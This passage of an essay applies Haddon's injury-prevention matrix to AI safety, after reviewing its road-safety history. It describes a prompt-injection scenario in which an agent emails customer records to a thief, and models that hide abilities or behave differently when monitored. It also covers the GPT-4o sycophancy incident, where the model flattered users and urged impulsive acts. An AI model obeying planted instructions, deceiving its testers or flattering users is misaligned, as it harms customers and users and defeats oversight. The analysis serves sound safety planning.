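Users can easily put a measure in the wrong row. Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, set out rules in 1998 to prevent this. The main one, the timing rule, is that a measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect, regardless of when it was installed. A smoke detector may be installed years before a fire, but it is an event-phase measure because it responds to smoke during the fire. A self-extinguishing cigarette is a pre-event measure because it goes out before it can set fire to a sofa.

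Runyan suggested that users complete a sentence for each idea, naming the measure, the factor it changes and the phase in which it takes effect. Haddon's machine example already groups measures by when they take effect. A manager decides whom to hire before any accident, but a worker's resistance to injury matters during one. Similarly, workers learn first aid in advance and use it after an accident.

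The timing rule works only after someone has decided what "the event" is. In a house fire, it could be when a cigarette falls into a wastebasket, the sofa catches fire, flames fill the room or carbon monoxide overcomes a child. Runyan considered the choice arbitrary but necessary. The choice can also change which phase a measure belongs to. An alarm that sounds a minute after the sofa catches fire belongs in the event phase if the event begins with the burning sofa, but in the pre-event phase if the event begins when flames fill the room.

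Some measures belong in two rows because harmful events recur. Punishing and rehabilitating a drunk driver after a crash is a post-event measure for that crash and a pre-event measure for any later crash the driver might cause. Investigating an accident also belongs in both rows. This overlap is reasonable, but anyone counting measures by phase has to decide whether to count these once or twice.

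Even experienced users have sorted similar things differently:

- In his late-1960s paper, Haddon listed fuel tank standards under the post-crash phase because they prevent fires after a crash. A few years later Baker and Haddon listed crash-resistant fuel systems under the crash phase.
- Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* puts the choice of a restraint or helmet in the pre-event row. People do choose before they drive, but under the timing rule a belt or helmet belongs in the event row.
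- A matrix from the telecommunications company BT, which Murray and colleagues reproduce, replaces the event phase with "at scene". That row includes crashworthy vehicles, which protect people during a crash, and also procedures for managing the scene, which begin when the crash is over.

Each placement has a sensible explanation. Three examples can't show how often people disagree, but they do show that clearly named rows don't guarantee consistent sorting. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved honesty from monitoring to alignment. Users of the Haddon matrix at least have a way to settle disputes, which is to agree on the event and then ask when the measure takes effect. The fuel tank would still be hard to place, because it has to withstand the impact to prevent the fire that follows.

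### Ten strategies for reducing damage

Haddon published an early version of his ten strategies in 1970, in a short paper called "On the Escape of Tigers" that dealt only with damage from energy. He came to consider this approach "in many respects more satisfactory" than the matrix. The final version, with one of Haddon's examples for each strategy, runs as follows:

1. Prevent the creation of the hazard (don't produce plutonium).
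2. Reduce the amount of the hazard (put less lead in paint).
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists (bolt or timber the roof of a mine).
4. Change how fast or where the hazard is released (fit brakes or shutoff valves).
5. Separate the hazard from what needs protection in time or space (build walkways over it).
6. Put a material barrier between them (wear surgeon's gloves).
7. Change the relevant basic qualities of the hazard (use roadside poles that break away when a car hits them).
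8. Make what needs protection more resistant (immunize people).
9. Begin to counter the damage already done (rescue the shipwrecked).
10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate (rebuild after an earthquake).

The matrix shows when a measure should work and which factor it should change, but its user still has to think of the measure. The list of strategies helps with that. Someone looking at an empty cell for the vehicle in the event phase could go through the list and ask whether a barrier, a slower release or a softer surface would help.

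Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, particularly value the first strategy because people tend to treat existing hazards as inevitable. For example, a safety committee for all-terrain vehicles will readily discuss helmets and training but is less likely to discuss whether anyone should make the vehicles.

The strategies also correspond roughly to the terms of the risk equation. The first, second and seventh reduce the hazard, the third to sixth mostly reduce exposure, and the eighth reduces vulnerability. The last two improve the ability to cope, the term that Hendrycks and Mazeika left without a research area.

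In this comparison, "exposure" covers Haddon's four separate ways of keeping a hazard from reaching people, all of which involve containing it, slowing it or moving it away. Monitoring, which Hendrycks and Mazeika matched to exposure, does none of these by itself.

### Active and passive protection

In the early 1960s Haddon also began to sort safety measures by how much they require of the people they protect. An active measure works only if each person does something, such as boiling drinking water. A passive measure, such as purifying the public supply, works without any action by those people. Haddon wanted proven passive measures to have much higher priority, because public health agencies had consistently found them more effective.

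Experience with safety belts supported his view. Baker and Haddon reported that most people found ways around the buzzers and warning lights that manufacturers added to 1972 models. Some 1974 models wouldn't start until the people in front had completed a sequence that included handling their belts. About half the drivers of those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Because nearly half the drivers with the lock still went unbelted, Baker and Haddon favoured airbags, which need no action from the driver.

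The active–passive distinction is separate from the matrix. A seat belt and an airbag can occupy the same cell, since both are vehicle equipment that works during a crash, yet Haddon would have ranked the airbag higher. His strongest advice about priorities therefore came from experience of how people behave, and a planner could follow it without using the matrix.

### Haddon's two cautions

Haddon warned that the matrix offers no formula, and the same is true of the ten strategies. Neither tool determines what a society should aim for. For example, someone has to decide to reduce workplace injuries before the matrix can help find ways to do it.

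He also cautioned that his approach centres on ways to reduce damage, and only secondarily on causes. Pasteurization makes milk safer even when nobody knows which germs it contained. Officials can evacuate the area around a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes.

Baker and Haddon concluded from this that nobody should choose countermeasures according to how important each cause is. Psychological and cultural factors may cause many crashes, but screening drivers psychologically could be a poor investment. Guardrails and airbags protect people whether a crash starts with drink, inexperience, ice or a burst tyre. A funder who divided a budget according to the importance of each cause would probably spend too little on guardrails and airbags.

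The argument is less decisive for research than for safety programmes, because officials choosing among existing measures can often ignore causes, while researchers who don't yet have a good measure may need to study causes to invent one. De Haven, for example, didn't need to know why his subjects had fallen, but he did need to know how impact injures a body.

### The gaps in road safety

In his late-1960s paper, Haddon described what was missing from each phase. Most existing work was on the pre-crash phase, and he wanted it to continue. Heavy drinking and badly designed roads contributed to many serious crashes. He also thought investigators underestimated vehicle faults because they rarely looked for them.

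The crash phase had received much less attention. For decades manufacturers had installed steering shafts that pointed at the driver's chest and could impale it in a crash. Doors came open in crashes and people fell out. Drivers who lost control ran into poles, bridge pillars and guardrails whose ends could pierce a car. Haddon wanted engineers to assume that some cars would always leave the road, and to remove these objects, shield them or design them to break away.

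Haddon considered the post-crash phase especially neglected. Nobody knew how many people died because of poor emergency care, but he put the number in the tens of thousands a year. He cited a survey of ambulance services in 133 cities and towns by Louis Kossuth, an Air Force colonel. In 38% of them, no agency controlled the setting up of ambulance services. Fewer than 60% specified what first aid equipment an ambulance had to carry, and 76% of the replies reported no specific training in removing injured people from wrecked vehicles. Military medics were already using helicopters to evacuate the wounded.

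Congress had passed two road safety acts in 1966, and the federal government was issuing standards under them. Haddon arranged these by phase too:

| Phase | Examples of the new standards |
|---|---|
| Pre-crash | Truck lighting, driver licensing, vehicle brakes |
| Crash | Energy-absorbing steering assemblies, safety belts, windshields, door locks, motorcycle helmets |
| Post-crash | Better state and local emergency systems, qualifications for attendants, fuel tanks that don't leak and catch fire |

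All three phases had standards by then, so the government was no longer concentrating only on preventing crashes. The table can't show how strict the standards were, how well states carried them out or how many people they saved.

### How many lives the vehicle standards saved

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has estimated the effects of vehicle safety technology several times. A figure of 328,551 lives, covering 1960 to 2002, still appears in some accounts of Haddon's work, but it is out of date. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, raised the total to 613,501 for 1960 to 2012. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives more than 860,000 for 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. Most of the latest increase comes from the longer period. Annual figures in Simons, Blincoe and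 Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, add up to about 249,000 lives for 2013 to 2019. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.)

Kahane started from records of people who had died, identified the safety equipment in each vehicle, and estimated how many more people would have died without it. He illustrated the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce these deaths by 12.1%, leaving 879. Lap and shoulder belts, if all the drivers wear them, prevent 42% of the remaining deaths, leaving 510. Airbags reduce the risk to belted drivers by another 25.3%, leaving about 381.

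The number of lives credited to each device depends on which device is counted first. Belts save 369 people in this example because the steering column has already saved 121. If belts were counted first, the same 42% would apply to all 1,000 drivers, and belts would save 420. The combined total would stay the same, but a ranking of devices by lives saved could change.

These figures are also much lower than the early estimates. In the late 1960s Haddon cited preliminary research suggesting that the new steering assemblies were reducing drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80%. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figure includes injuries and the later one counts only deaths in frontal crashes. Even so, a planner who used the early estimate to set priorities would probably have expected far too much from steering columns. NHTSA began evaluating its standards in 1975 and had published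 82 evaluations by the time of Kahane's report. The matrix included costs and effects from the start, but it took decades to get dependable numbers for them.

Most of the benefit came from technology that works during a crash. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), measures such as belts, airbags and stronger doors saved 561,460 of the 613,501 lives, or about 92%. Belts alone saved 329,715. This strongly supports Haddon's view that a field working only on crash prevention was missing a large opportunity to save lives.

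Kahane excluded road design, campaigns against drunk driving and emergency medicine, so his total omits most pre-event measures and nearly all post-event care. The 92% for the event phase is therefore not a share of all road safety gains. We still can't say from these figures whether better ambulance services saved the tens of thousands of people a year that Haddon hoped for.

Kahane did estimate the combined effect of everything he left out. Deaths per mile travelled among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology reduced the risk by 56% and all other influences together reduced it by 57%, which leaves 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19%, of the original risk. The other influences include better roads and medicine, but also changes not made for safety, such as a smaller share of young drivers.

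### How much of this the matrix can explain

Haddon's matrix can't be credited with saving all these lives, partly because much of the work came before it. De Haven published his study of falls in 1942. Manufacturers offered factory-fitted lap belts on some cars from 1956, and American cars had improved windshields by the autumn of 1965. Murray and colleagues date the matrix to the 1960s, and Science Serving Society's *Environment, roadway, and vehicle* dates the nine-cell version to 1972. By either date, engineers already knew a good deal about protecting people in crashes.

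People had also found some of the gaps without a grid. In a 1966 report on accidental injury, the US National Academy of Sciences described untrained ambulance attendants, unsuitable vehicles and overcrowded emergency departments. Haddon quoted the report at length as evidence for his post-crash phase. His scheme put emergency care next to steering columns and drunk driving, so that readers could see all three as parts of one subject.

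The 1966 acts also mattered because they gave the government power to set standards, and a matrix alone couldn't have compelled a manufacturer to change a steering column. Manufacturers adopted some equipment voluntarily, and Simons and colleagues separate the benefits of those changes from the benefits they attribute to the federal standards. In 1968 voluntary changes saved 669 people and the standards saved 143. The standards overtook voluntary changes in 1986, and in 2019 they saved 27,723 people, compared with 12,376 for voluntary changes.

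Changes in behaviour also account for part of the gain. Kahane found only one sudden improvement in the safety of vehicles on the road, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to start wearing the seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

Haddon's way of thinking probably still influenced road safety. He was the first director of the federal road safety agency and was sorting its standards by phase while the agency was still issuing them, so the phases probably affected what it worked on. But the scheme's effect is hard to separate from that of Haddon himself, who also brought medical training, knowledge of the crash research and the authority of his office.

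The idea of covering every phase has lasted. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* describes a current approach with five parts: safer roads, safer people, safer vehicles, safer speeds, and better post-crash care. The first four are things to make safer and the fifth refers to a phase, so the agency has kept part of Haddon's scheme but not his grid.

### Criticism of the matrix

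Murray and colleagues trace one criticism to the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who argued in 2001 that Haddon's preference for passive protection led him to push for airbags and may have delayed laws requiring people to wear belts. Later figures lend this some support, since belts have saved more people than any other vehicle technology and laws did a great deal to increase their use. But in the early 1970s, Haddon had evidence that advertisements and buzzers didn't work and little reason to expect that most drivers would ever buckle up.

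The criticism applies much more to his preference for passive measures than to the matrix. A belt law would fit in the 12-cell version, under the social environment in the event phase, and an empty cell there might have prompted someone to propose one. But using the matrix doesn't stop a planner from wrongly dismissing an option.

Mooren and Grzebieta raised other objections in 2010, which Murray and colleagues also report. When an organization introduces many measures at once, it is hard to tell which of them worked, and the matrix is of doubtful value for making predictions. The second objection is mainly a warning against expecting too much of the matrix, since Haddon never presented it as a predictive model. The first is more serious because Haddon recommended combining measures from all three phases. The more closely planners follow that advice, the harder it is to isolate the effect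 of each measure, which they need to know to set priorities by cost and effect.

Mooren and Grzebieta also questioned whether the matrix is a systems model. Road safety specialists now start from the fact that people make mistakes and have fragile bodies, then study how roads, speed and vehicles interact. Haddon's arrows between cells could represent some of these interactions. But in the usual grid, speed goes in a single cell, even though it affects both whether a driver can avoid a crash and how badly the crash injures people.

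Other writers have preferred different categories. Science Serving Society describes the matrix but then divides the subject into factors that involve road users and factors that don't. The chapter opens with a crash whose contributing factors fall into more than half of Haddon's nine cells. That spread helps someone trying to prevent the next such crash, because each cell suggests a different place to act, but two broad categories are easier to use for an author who wants to discuss each factor once.

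### Did the matrix change what people chose to do?

The most detailed evidence comes from companies. Murray and colleagues describe how Wolseley used an extended version of the matrix to shape its road safety programme. In 2004, an insurer's risk engineer assessed the company on 14 areas, with about 30 questions in each. Wolseley scored 53%, against an average of 68% for all the fleets in the comparison, and set up a committee to act on the findings. Wolseley's score rose to 78% in 2006 and 91% in 2009, while its annual rate of third-party claims fell from 60 to 32 per 100 vehicles.

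Community involvement improved most, from 36% to 93%. The other fleets also scored lowest in this area, averaging 46%. This is consistent with the idea that a wide set of categories helps people notice work they would otherwise leave out. Wolseley also began to look at management and journey planning when it investigated collisions. Such investigations usually focus on driver error.

Still, we can't tell from this case how much the matrix contributed. Wolseley also had a new safety manager, a committee with members from across the company and an insurer checking its progress, and any of these could have reduced claims. Murray and colleagues don't compare Wolseley with a similar company that did the same things without a matrix. They also acknowledge that organizations choose measures for many other reasons, including budgets, competing priorities and "lines of least resistance".

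The number of entries in a cell of the matrix is a poor measure of whether that cell needs more work. BT's matrix has more than 40 entries for the period before a drive, six at the scene and about a dozen afterwards. A telecommunications company can do a lot about training, schedules and routes, but much less about the fraction of a second when two vehicles collide. It can buy crashworthy vehicles, which is a single entry but possibly one of the most valuable in the table.

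There is less evidence about how the matrix affected research choices. Murray and colleagues count more than 130 studies that cite Haddon's 1972 paper, on subjects including burns, drug safety and pesticide poisoning. The citations show that researchers found his ideas useful, but many may have chosen their subject first and used the matrix to organize it. A Swedish group's use of the matrix was closer to what Haddon had in mind. The group used it to review bus and coach crashes, examined whether seat belts would have reduced the injuries, and drew attention to the difficulty of deciding whom to treat first when a crash injures many people. This work covered both the crash and its aftermath, though the group might well have studied both without the matrix.

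## Building a phase-by-factor matrix for AI

The nearest thing to a Haddon matrix for AI covers highly automated vehicles. Transport and injury-prevention researchers proposed it in the journal Injury Prevention in 2019, combining it with the Swiss cheese model of accidents. That model pictures safety measures as slices of cheese, one behind another, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

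An earlier matrix dealt with cars whose drivers have to be ready to take over at any moment. The 2019 group considered cars whose software does all the driving, at least in certain areas or conditions. The group renamed the driver column "human", split the vehicle into software and hardware, and split the physical environment into roads and communications networks. With the social environment, that makes six columns. The group wanted each column to make up for weaknesses in the others, so they thought the matrix would have to become more like a continuum, in which several parties share a function.

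Two car safety devices help explain their concern. Airbags, the passive protection that Haddon favoured, killed children and shorter women in front seats because designers had assumed an adult man sitting upright. Cars with anti-lock brakes were 24% more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants than the same models without the brakes. Drivers without training found the brakes erratic, and drivers who knew them well drove in more dangerous conditions. A planner could have put both devices in their obvious cells in Haddon's matrix without noticing either problem.

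Nobody appears to have published a Haddon matrix for AI in general, though some researchers have sorted AI risks or incidents by time. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from existing frameworks and placed 13% of them before deployment and 62% after it. Haddon's phases are instead divided by when the harm occurs. A company may run a system for a year before it hurts anyone, so all three phases can fall after deployment.

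*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) borrows from epidemic surveillance to divide the life cycle of AI incidents into six phases. For autonomous vehicles, the paper compares the phases inferred from a public incident database with those inferred from mandatory reports to California's motor vehicle department. The two agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data did better than the statistics. Sorting AI incidents by phase will probably require detailed accounts of them, because counts from news reports aren't enough.

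### The four columns

Users of the matrix may rename the factors to suit their subject, according to *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*, which applies it to medical care in war. For AI, the columns could be:

- **People and institutions at risk**, in place of the host. They include people who never use the system, such as a customer whose records an AI agent leaks.
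- **The model**, in place of the vehicle that carries the damaging energy.
- **The technical setting**, in place of the physical environment. It covers the tools, permissions, stored data and other software around the model.
- **Laboratories, markets and law**, in place of the social environment.

The last two columns reflect the assumption, which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* takes from safety engineering, that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. An analyst also has to look at how people use the system and at the institutions around it.

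An institution can belong in two columns. A hospital, for example, may suffer when an AI system fails, and it may also set the rules for using one. Each of the hospital's safety measures can be placed according to what it changes. Paper records that keep the hospital running during a failure reduce its vulnerability, so they belong in the column for people and institutions at risk. A rule against using chatbots for diagnosis belongs in the column for laboratories, markets and law.

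### Choosing the event

The rows depend on what the planner calls the event, and with AI there are several candidates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends writing out a scenario as a chain from the first hazard to the final harm and marking where a safety barrier could work or fail.

Suppose a company's AI agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions from a thief. The agent writes a command to email customer records to a stranger, which is the unsafe output. Its email tool sends the records, which is the unsafe action. The thief then uses them to steal from customers' bank accounts, and that is the harm. The table shows where five measures go under each choice of event:

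| Measure | Event is the unsafe output | Event is the unsafe action | Event is the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore hidden instructions | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Have an employee approve each command before it runs | Post-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Cut off the email tool after it sends a few records | Post-event | Event | Pre-event |
| Have banks block suspicious payments | Post-event | Post-event | Event |
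| Refund the customers | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

Four of the five measures are post-event if the event is the unsafe output, but only the refund is if the event is the harm. Someone counting the same measures by phase could therefore report that post-event work was plentiful or scarce, depending on which event they chose.

People who plan for other disasters also have to choose which event defines the phases. *Estimation of radiation-induced health hazards from a “dirty bomb” attack with radiocesium* calculates how much radiation people would absorb near an explosion. If all the particles are small enough to breathe in, the dose is about 141 millisieverts when everyone gets out within 30 minutes and 848 when evacuation takes three hours. Evacuation is a post-event measure if the event is the explosion, but an event-phase measure if the event is people absorbing radiation.

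For AI in general, it makes sense to start the event when a hazard begins to act, such as when an attacker's instructions reach the system or when the model's own tendency to deceive starts to affect its behaviour. The event ends when the system's behaviour no longer affects anyone. This starting point is close to how Baker and Haddon treated polio, where the event phase begins once the virus has entered the body. It also means that training a model to ignore hidden instructions moves from the pre-event row to the event row, because the training takes effect after the instructions arrive.

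### The twelve cells

Haddon sorted countermeasures, so the simplest way to place a line of research in the matrix is by the countermeasure it is meant to improve. The entries below are examples and don't indicate how much research each cell receives.

| Phase | People and institutions at risk | Model | Technical setting | Laboratories, markets and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | AI literacy: helping people decide what to use a chatbot for | Value learning; removal of dangerous abilities | Finding and patching flaws in the software around the model | Auditing tools; forecasting tools for decision-makers; safety culture |
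| Event | Overreliance: helping users question an answer and override it | Adversarial training; recognition of users at risk of suicide | Anomaly detection with a fail-safe; limits on permissions | High-reliability organizations: how staff notice trouble and stop it |
| Post-event | Treatment and support for people who have been harmed | Tracing a fault and correcting the model | Revoking stolen access; restoring lost data | Incident reporting; liability law |

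Some measures for medical chatbots show how the cells differ in practice. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* offers a guide for patients, a training curriculum for clinicians, and a form for reporting incidents and near misses. The guide could fit in the pre-event row, if it persuades a patient to see a doctor instead, or in the event row, if it helps the patient doubt a bad answer. The reporting form belongs in the bottom right cell. It also belongs in the pre-event row if people use the reports to prevent the next incident, as with Haddon's accident investigations.

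Liability law has a similar double role. Damages compensate people after the event, and the threat of damages may also make a company more careful before the next release. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts now have to decide whether existing law covers technology companies whose chatbots contribute to self-harm or violence.

Evaluations are harder to place. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tests a set of criteria for rating chatbots, including whether they detect possible risk, ask about it when necessary and guide the user to human care. A chatbot that does these things protects the user during the event. The test itself protects people only if a developer responds to a bad score by improving the chatbot or delaying its release.

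#### The timing rule

In adversarial training, developers attack a model as they train it and teach it to respond properly. Under the timing rule it belongs in the event row, like vaccination, because it takes effect when a real attacker's input arrives. Many people would call it prevention because developers do it before deployment.

Removing a dangerous ability belongs in the pre-event row, because a model that can't explain how to build a bomb can't help an attacker build one. Hendrycks and colleagues warned, however, that developers may find it hard to tell whether an ability has been removed or only hidden. If a clever prompt can bring it back, the developers have built an event-phase defence instead, and a weaker one than they think. The timing rule is useful because it makes a planner ask what will happen during an attack.

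#### Where the four areas go

Under one reasonable placement, the 12 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues listed occupy six of the 12 cells:

- **Robustness:** both problems (rare events and adversaries) go in the event row under the model.
- **Monitoring:** anomaly detection goes in the event row under the technical setting, and representative outputs in the event row under the model. The search for hidden functionality goes in the pre-event row under the model, assuming that developers fix what they find.
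- **Alignment:** value learning, translating values into action and proxy gaming go in the pre-event row under the model. Value clarification goes in the pre-event row under laboratories, markets and law, because it helps people decide what goals to set. Work on unintended consequences is mostly about the model, but its phase varies. An agent that prefers reversible actions, for example, makes it easier to undo damage after the event.
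- **Systemic safety:** cybersecurity goes mainly in the pre-event row under the technical setting, and better institutional decisions in the pre-event row under laboratories, markets and law.

Eight of the 12 problems are in the model column, and none is in the column for people and institutions at risk. The post-event row has little besides reversible actions, although Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that anomaly detectors could help explain how an anomaly arose, which would be useful to an investigator afterwards.

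Other people could place some of these differently. Hendrycks and colleagues considered progress in robustness and monitoring "key to mitigating proxy gaming", and both mostly work during the event. If a company discovers a hidden ability and cancels the release, the search has worked through the company's decision without changing the model. Monitoring is spread across the matrix because its effect depends on what people do with the information.

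Robustness and alignment are much easier to tell apart in the matrix. Both concern the model, but alignment removes a hazard in advance, while robustness helps the model withstand it when it occurs. The four-area division and the matrix agree quite well on this distinction.

### Whose vulnerability?

The frames differ more over vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika explained the term with the examples of protective clothing for chemical plant workers and seatbelts for people in cars, where the vulnerable party is the person who may be hurt. They then wrote that robustness research reduces vulnerability, although it usually makes the AI system less vulnerable rather than people. The wet-floor footnote in the 2021 paper makes the same switch, from the resilience of young adults to making "systems" less vulnerable.

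This is technically correct, because Hendrycks and Mazeika defined exposure to include people, property and systems. An attack is a hazard to which an AI system is exposed and can be vulnerable. But people usually care about the attack because of what the system may then do to someone, and that requires a second calculation, in which the failed AI system is the hazard and people are at risk.

The agent that leaks customer records can illustrate this with some invented numbers. It reads 1,000 pages with hidden instructions, obeys them 20% of the time and leaks one customer's record each time. Half of the leaks lead to a theft:

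1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 thefts

If better adversarial training halves the agent's vulnerability, thefts fall to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. If better checks by banks halve the customers' vulnerability instead, thefts also fall to 50, so the two measures look interchangeable so far.

If a dishonest employee also steals 200 records, half of which would again lead to thefts, there are 200 thefts in total with no new protection. Adversarial training reduces this to 150, because it does nothing about the employee. The bank's checks reduce it to 100 because, like a guardrail, they work regardless of the cause.

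From the customers' point of view, robustness has therefore reduced the hazard, as alignment does, but neither has made them better able to withstand a leak. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that systemic safety reduces vulnerability to systemic risks, so it could include work that helps people withstand harm, but their description doesn't mention the people who might be hurt. The Haddon matrix puts those people and the model in separate columns, so a planner is less likely to assume that strengthening the model also makes people better protected.

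Some AI systems, such as malware detectors, protect people. Making them harder to fool strengthens a barrier between attackers and the public, which reduces the public's exposure. "Robustness" can therefore refer to a change in any of three factors, depending on whether the AI system is what gets harmed, the source of the danger or the protection against it.

*Understanding AI Harms*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, makes a related distinction by treating harm to an AI system as a separate category. Examples include attacks that make a system perform worse or extract sensitive data from it. This separation seems sensible, as long as the analyst also asks who suffers when the system fails.

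### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT and published two accounts of what happened, which makes the case a good one for comparing the two frames. The update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please its users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

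OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

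OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test that could affect the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

#### What each frame leads an investigator to ask

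An investigator using the four-area division would probably begin with alignment. Users' approval served as a proxy for what was good for them, and training pushed the model toward that proxy. This is called proxy gaming, and the term would lead the investigator to existing research on why it happens and how to prevent it. Under monitoring, the investigator would ask why no test had caught the problem. Robustness would contribute less, since nobody attacked the system. Systemic safety should lead the investigator to ask how the company decided to release the update, at least if they had read Hendrycks and Mazeika on safety culture and competition.

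The division therefore covers most of what went wrong before the release. It also gives the investigator a better idea of the mechanism than the matrix does, since the "pre-event, model" cell only identifies where to look.

With the matrix, the investigator would first have to define the event. A natural choice is the period from 24 April, when users began to receive the new responses, until the previous version was back. The event row then raises questions that don't come up under any of the four areas unless someone thinks of them:

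- Could users tell that the model had changed? OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes said too little.
- Could the technical setting limit the damage? Staff were able to change the system prompt well before they could replace the model.
- Who had the authority to withdraw the update, and what evidence did they need? The company watched early use for two days before it acted.

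In the post-event row, the model and technical cells are fairly easy to fill because the company studied the failure and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. The cell for people at risk is harder to fill because neither account describes any effort to find or help users who had acted on the model's advice, even though ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out earlier in the same week as the second. In it, the company blamed a training fault, too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised better training, more testing and more user control. It didn't mention the testers' doubts or the decision to overrule them. An investigator who filled in the grid from this account would have found very little to write in the pre-event cell for laboratories, and would have had a reason to ask about the gap.

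OpenAI corrected that omission within days, apparently without a matrix. Outsiders also asked about the aftermath without one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify the resulting harms and compare the company's statements with its actions. An article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted the brief. The matrix could have led someone to these questions sooner, but one case examined in hindsight can't show that it would have.

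The people at risk had also helped to train the model, because their ratings became part of its reward, and neither frame fits this well. Drivers' preferences don't change the design of their cars so quickly. An investigator could record this influence with Haddon's arrows between cells, but could miss it by using only the 12 boxes.

### How far the analogy with injury goes

Haddon could study burns, crashes and electrocutions together because energy does the damage in all of them. AI harms share no such agent. CSET notes that in 2019 criminals used an AI-generated imitation to defraud a British firm of €220,000. For chatbots alone, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 22 types of risk and harm in 32 conceptual articles and arranged them in five overlapping groups. Sycophancy is in the group for unsafe outputs, while emotional dependence appears under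 both psychological and behavioural harm. In many of these cases information passes from the system to the victim, but a self-driving car does its damage with ordinary mechanical energy.

The lack of a common agent makes it harder to estimate what a measure will achieve. De Haven could calculate the forces in a fall, but nobody has a similar formula for how much flattery a lonely person can tolerate. Finding out whether a measure in the AI matrix works will usually require a trial, as it did for seat belt advertisements. More broadly, Hoffmann (2025) suggests in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the recent surge in incidents shows prevention falling short, and attributes this to limited understanding.

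Haddon's agents of injury included both energy that strikes the body and "negative agents," things whose absence causes injury, such as warmth in the case of frostbite. A chatbot that ignores signs that its user is suicidal may likewise do harm by what it fails to provide. The suicide-risk criteria allow for this, because a neglectful response can receive the worst rating.

#### Slow harms

Haddon also proposed limiting the word "injury" to damage that shows within 48 hours. He observed that people call the effect of a brief, heavy exposure to toxic gas an injury, but call the eventual effect of long exposure to low concentrations a disease. By that standard, many AI harms are more like diseases. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, and doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose some of their skill at diagnosis.

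This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because planners have long used the matrix for diseases. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* equates the three rows with primary, secondary and tertiary prevention, which roughly mean preventing a disease, catching it early and limiting its lasting effects. For dependence on chatbots, the top row could contain designs that don't encourage it, the middle row ways to recognize it early, and the bottom row help for people who want to stop.

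The boundaries between the rows become less certain for slow harms. Two sensible people could disagree by months about when a user became dependent, and so about whether a measure came before or during the event. It would therefore be unwise to draw conclusions from the number of entries in each row for these harms.

#### Systems that change

Haddon distinguished lifeless vehicles, such as a car or a power line, from living vectors, such as a venomous animal. A model is lifeless, but like a vector, it can change its behaviour in response to the measures people take against it. Hendrycks and colleagues described simple digital organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them, "play dead" during the test and behave differently afterwards. They thought advanced AI could come to deceive people for a similar reason, if deception earned it more approval in training.

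People also adapt to safety measures, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes. AI is unusual in that the vehicle itself, the AI model, may adapt. A safety test in the pre-event row can then give a false result and lead people to relax the protections in the event row, which makes the cells less independent than they look. To allow for this, a planner can include some measures that don't depend on how the model behaves in tests. For example, an agent without access to customer records can't email them to anyone, however it behaved in tests.

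Models also change because developers keep updating them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts an established hazard analysis method to AI and adds a class of losses that occur when retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. Engineers using the older method didn't usually consider these losses, because they applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. The vehicle researchers had similarly noted in 2019 that frequent updates can change the conditions under which an automated car is safe to use.

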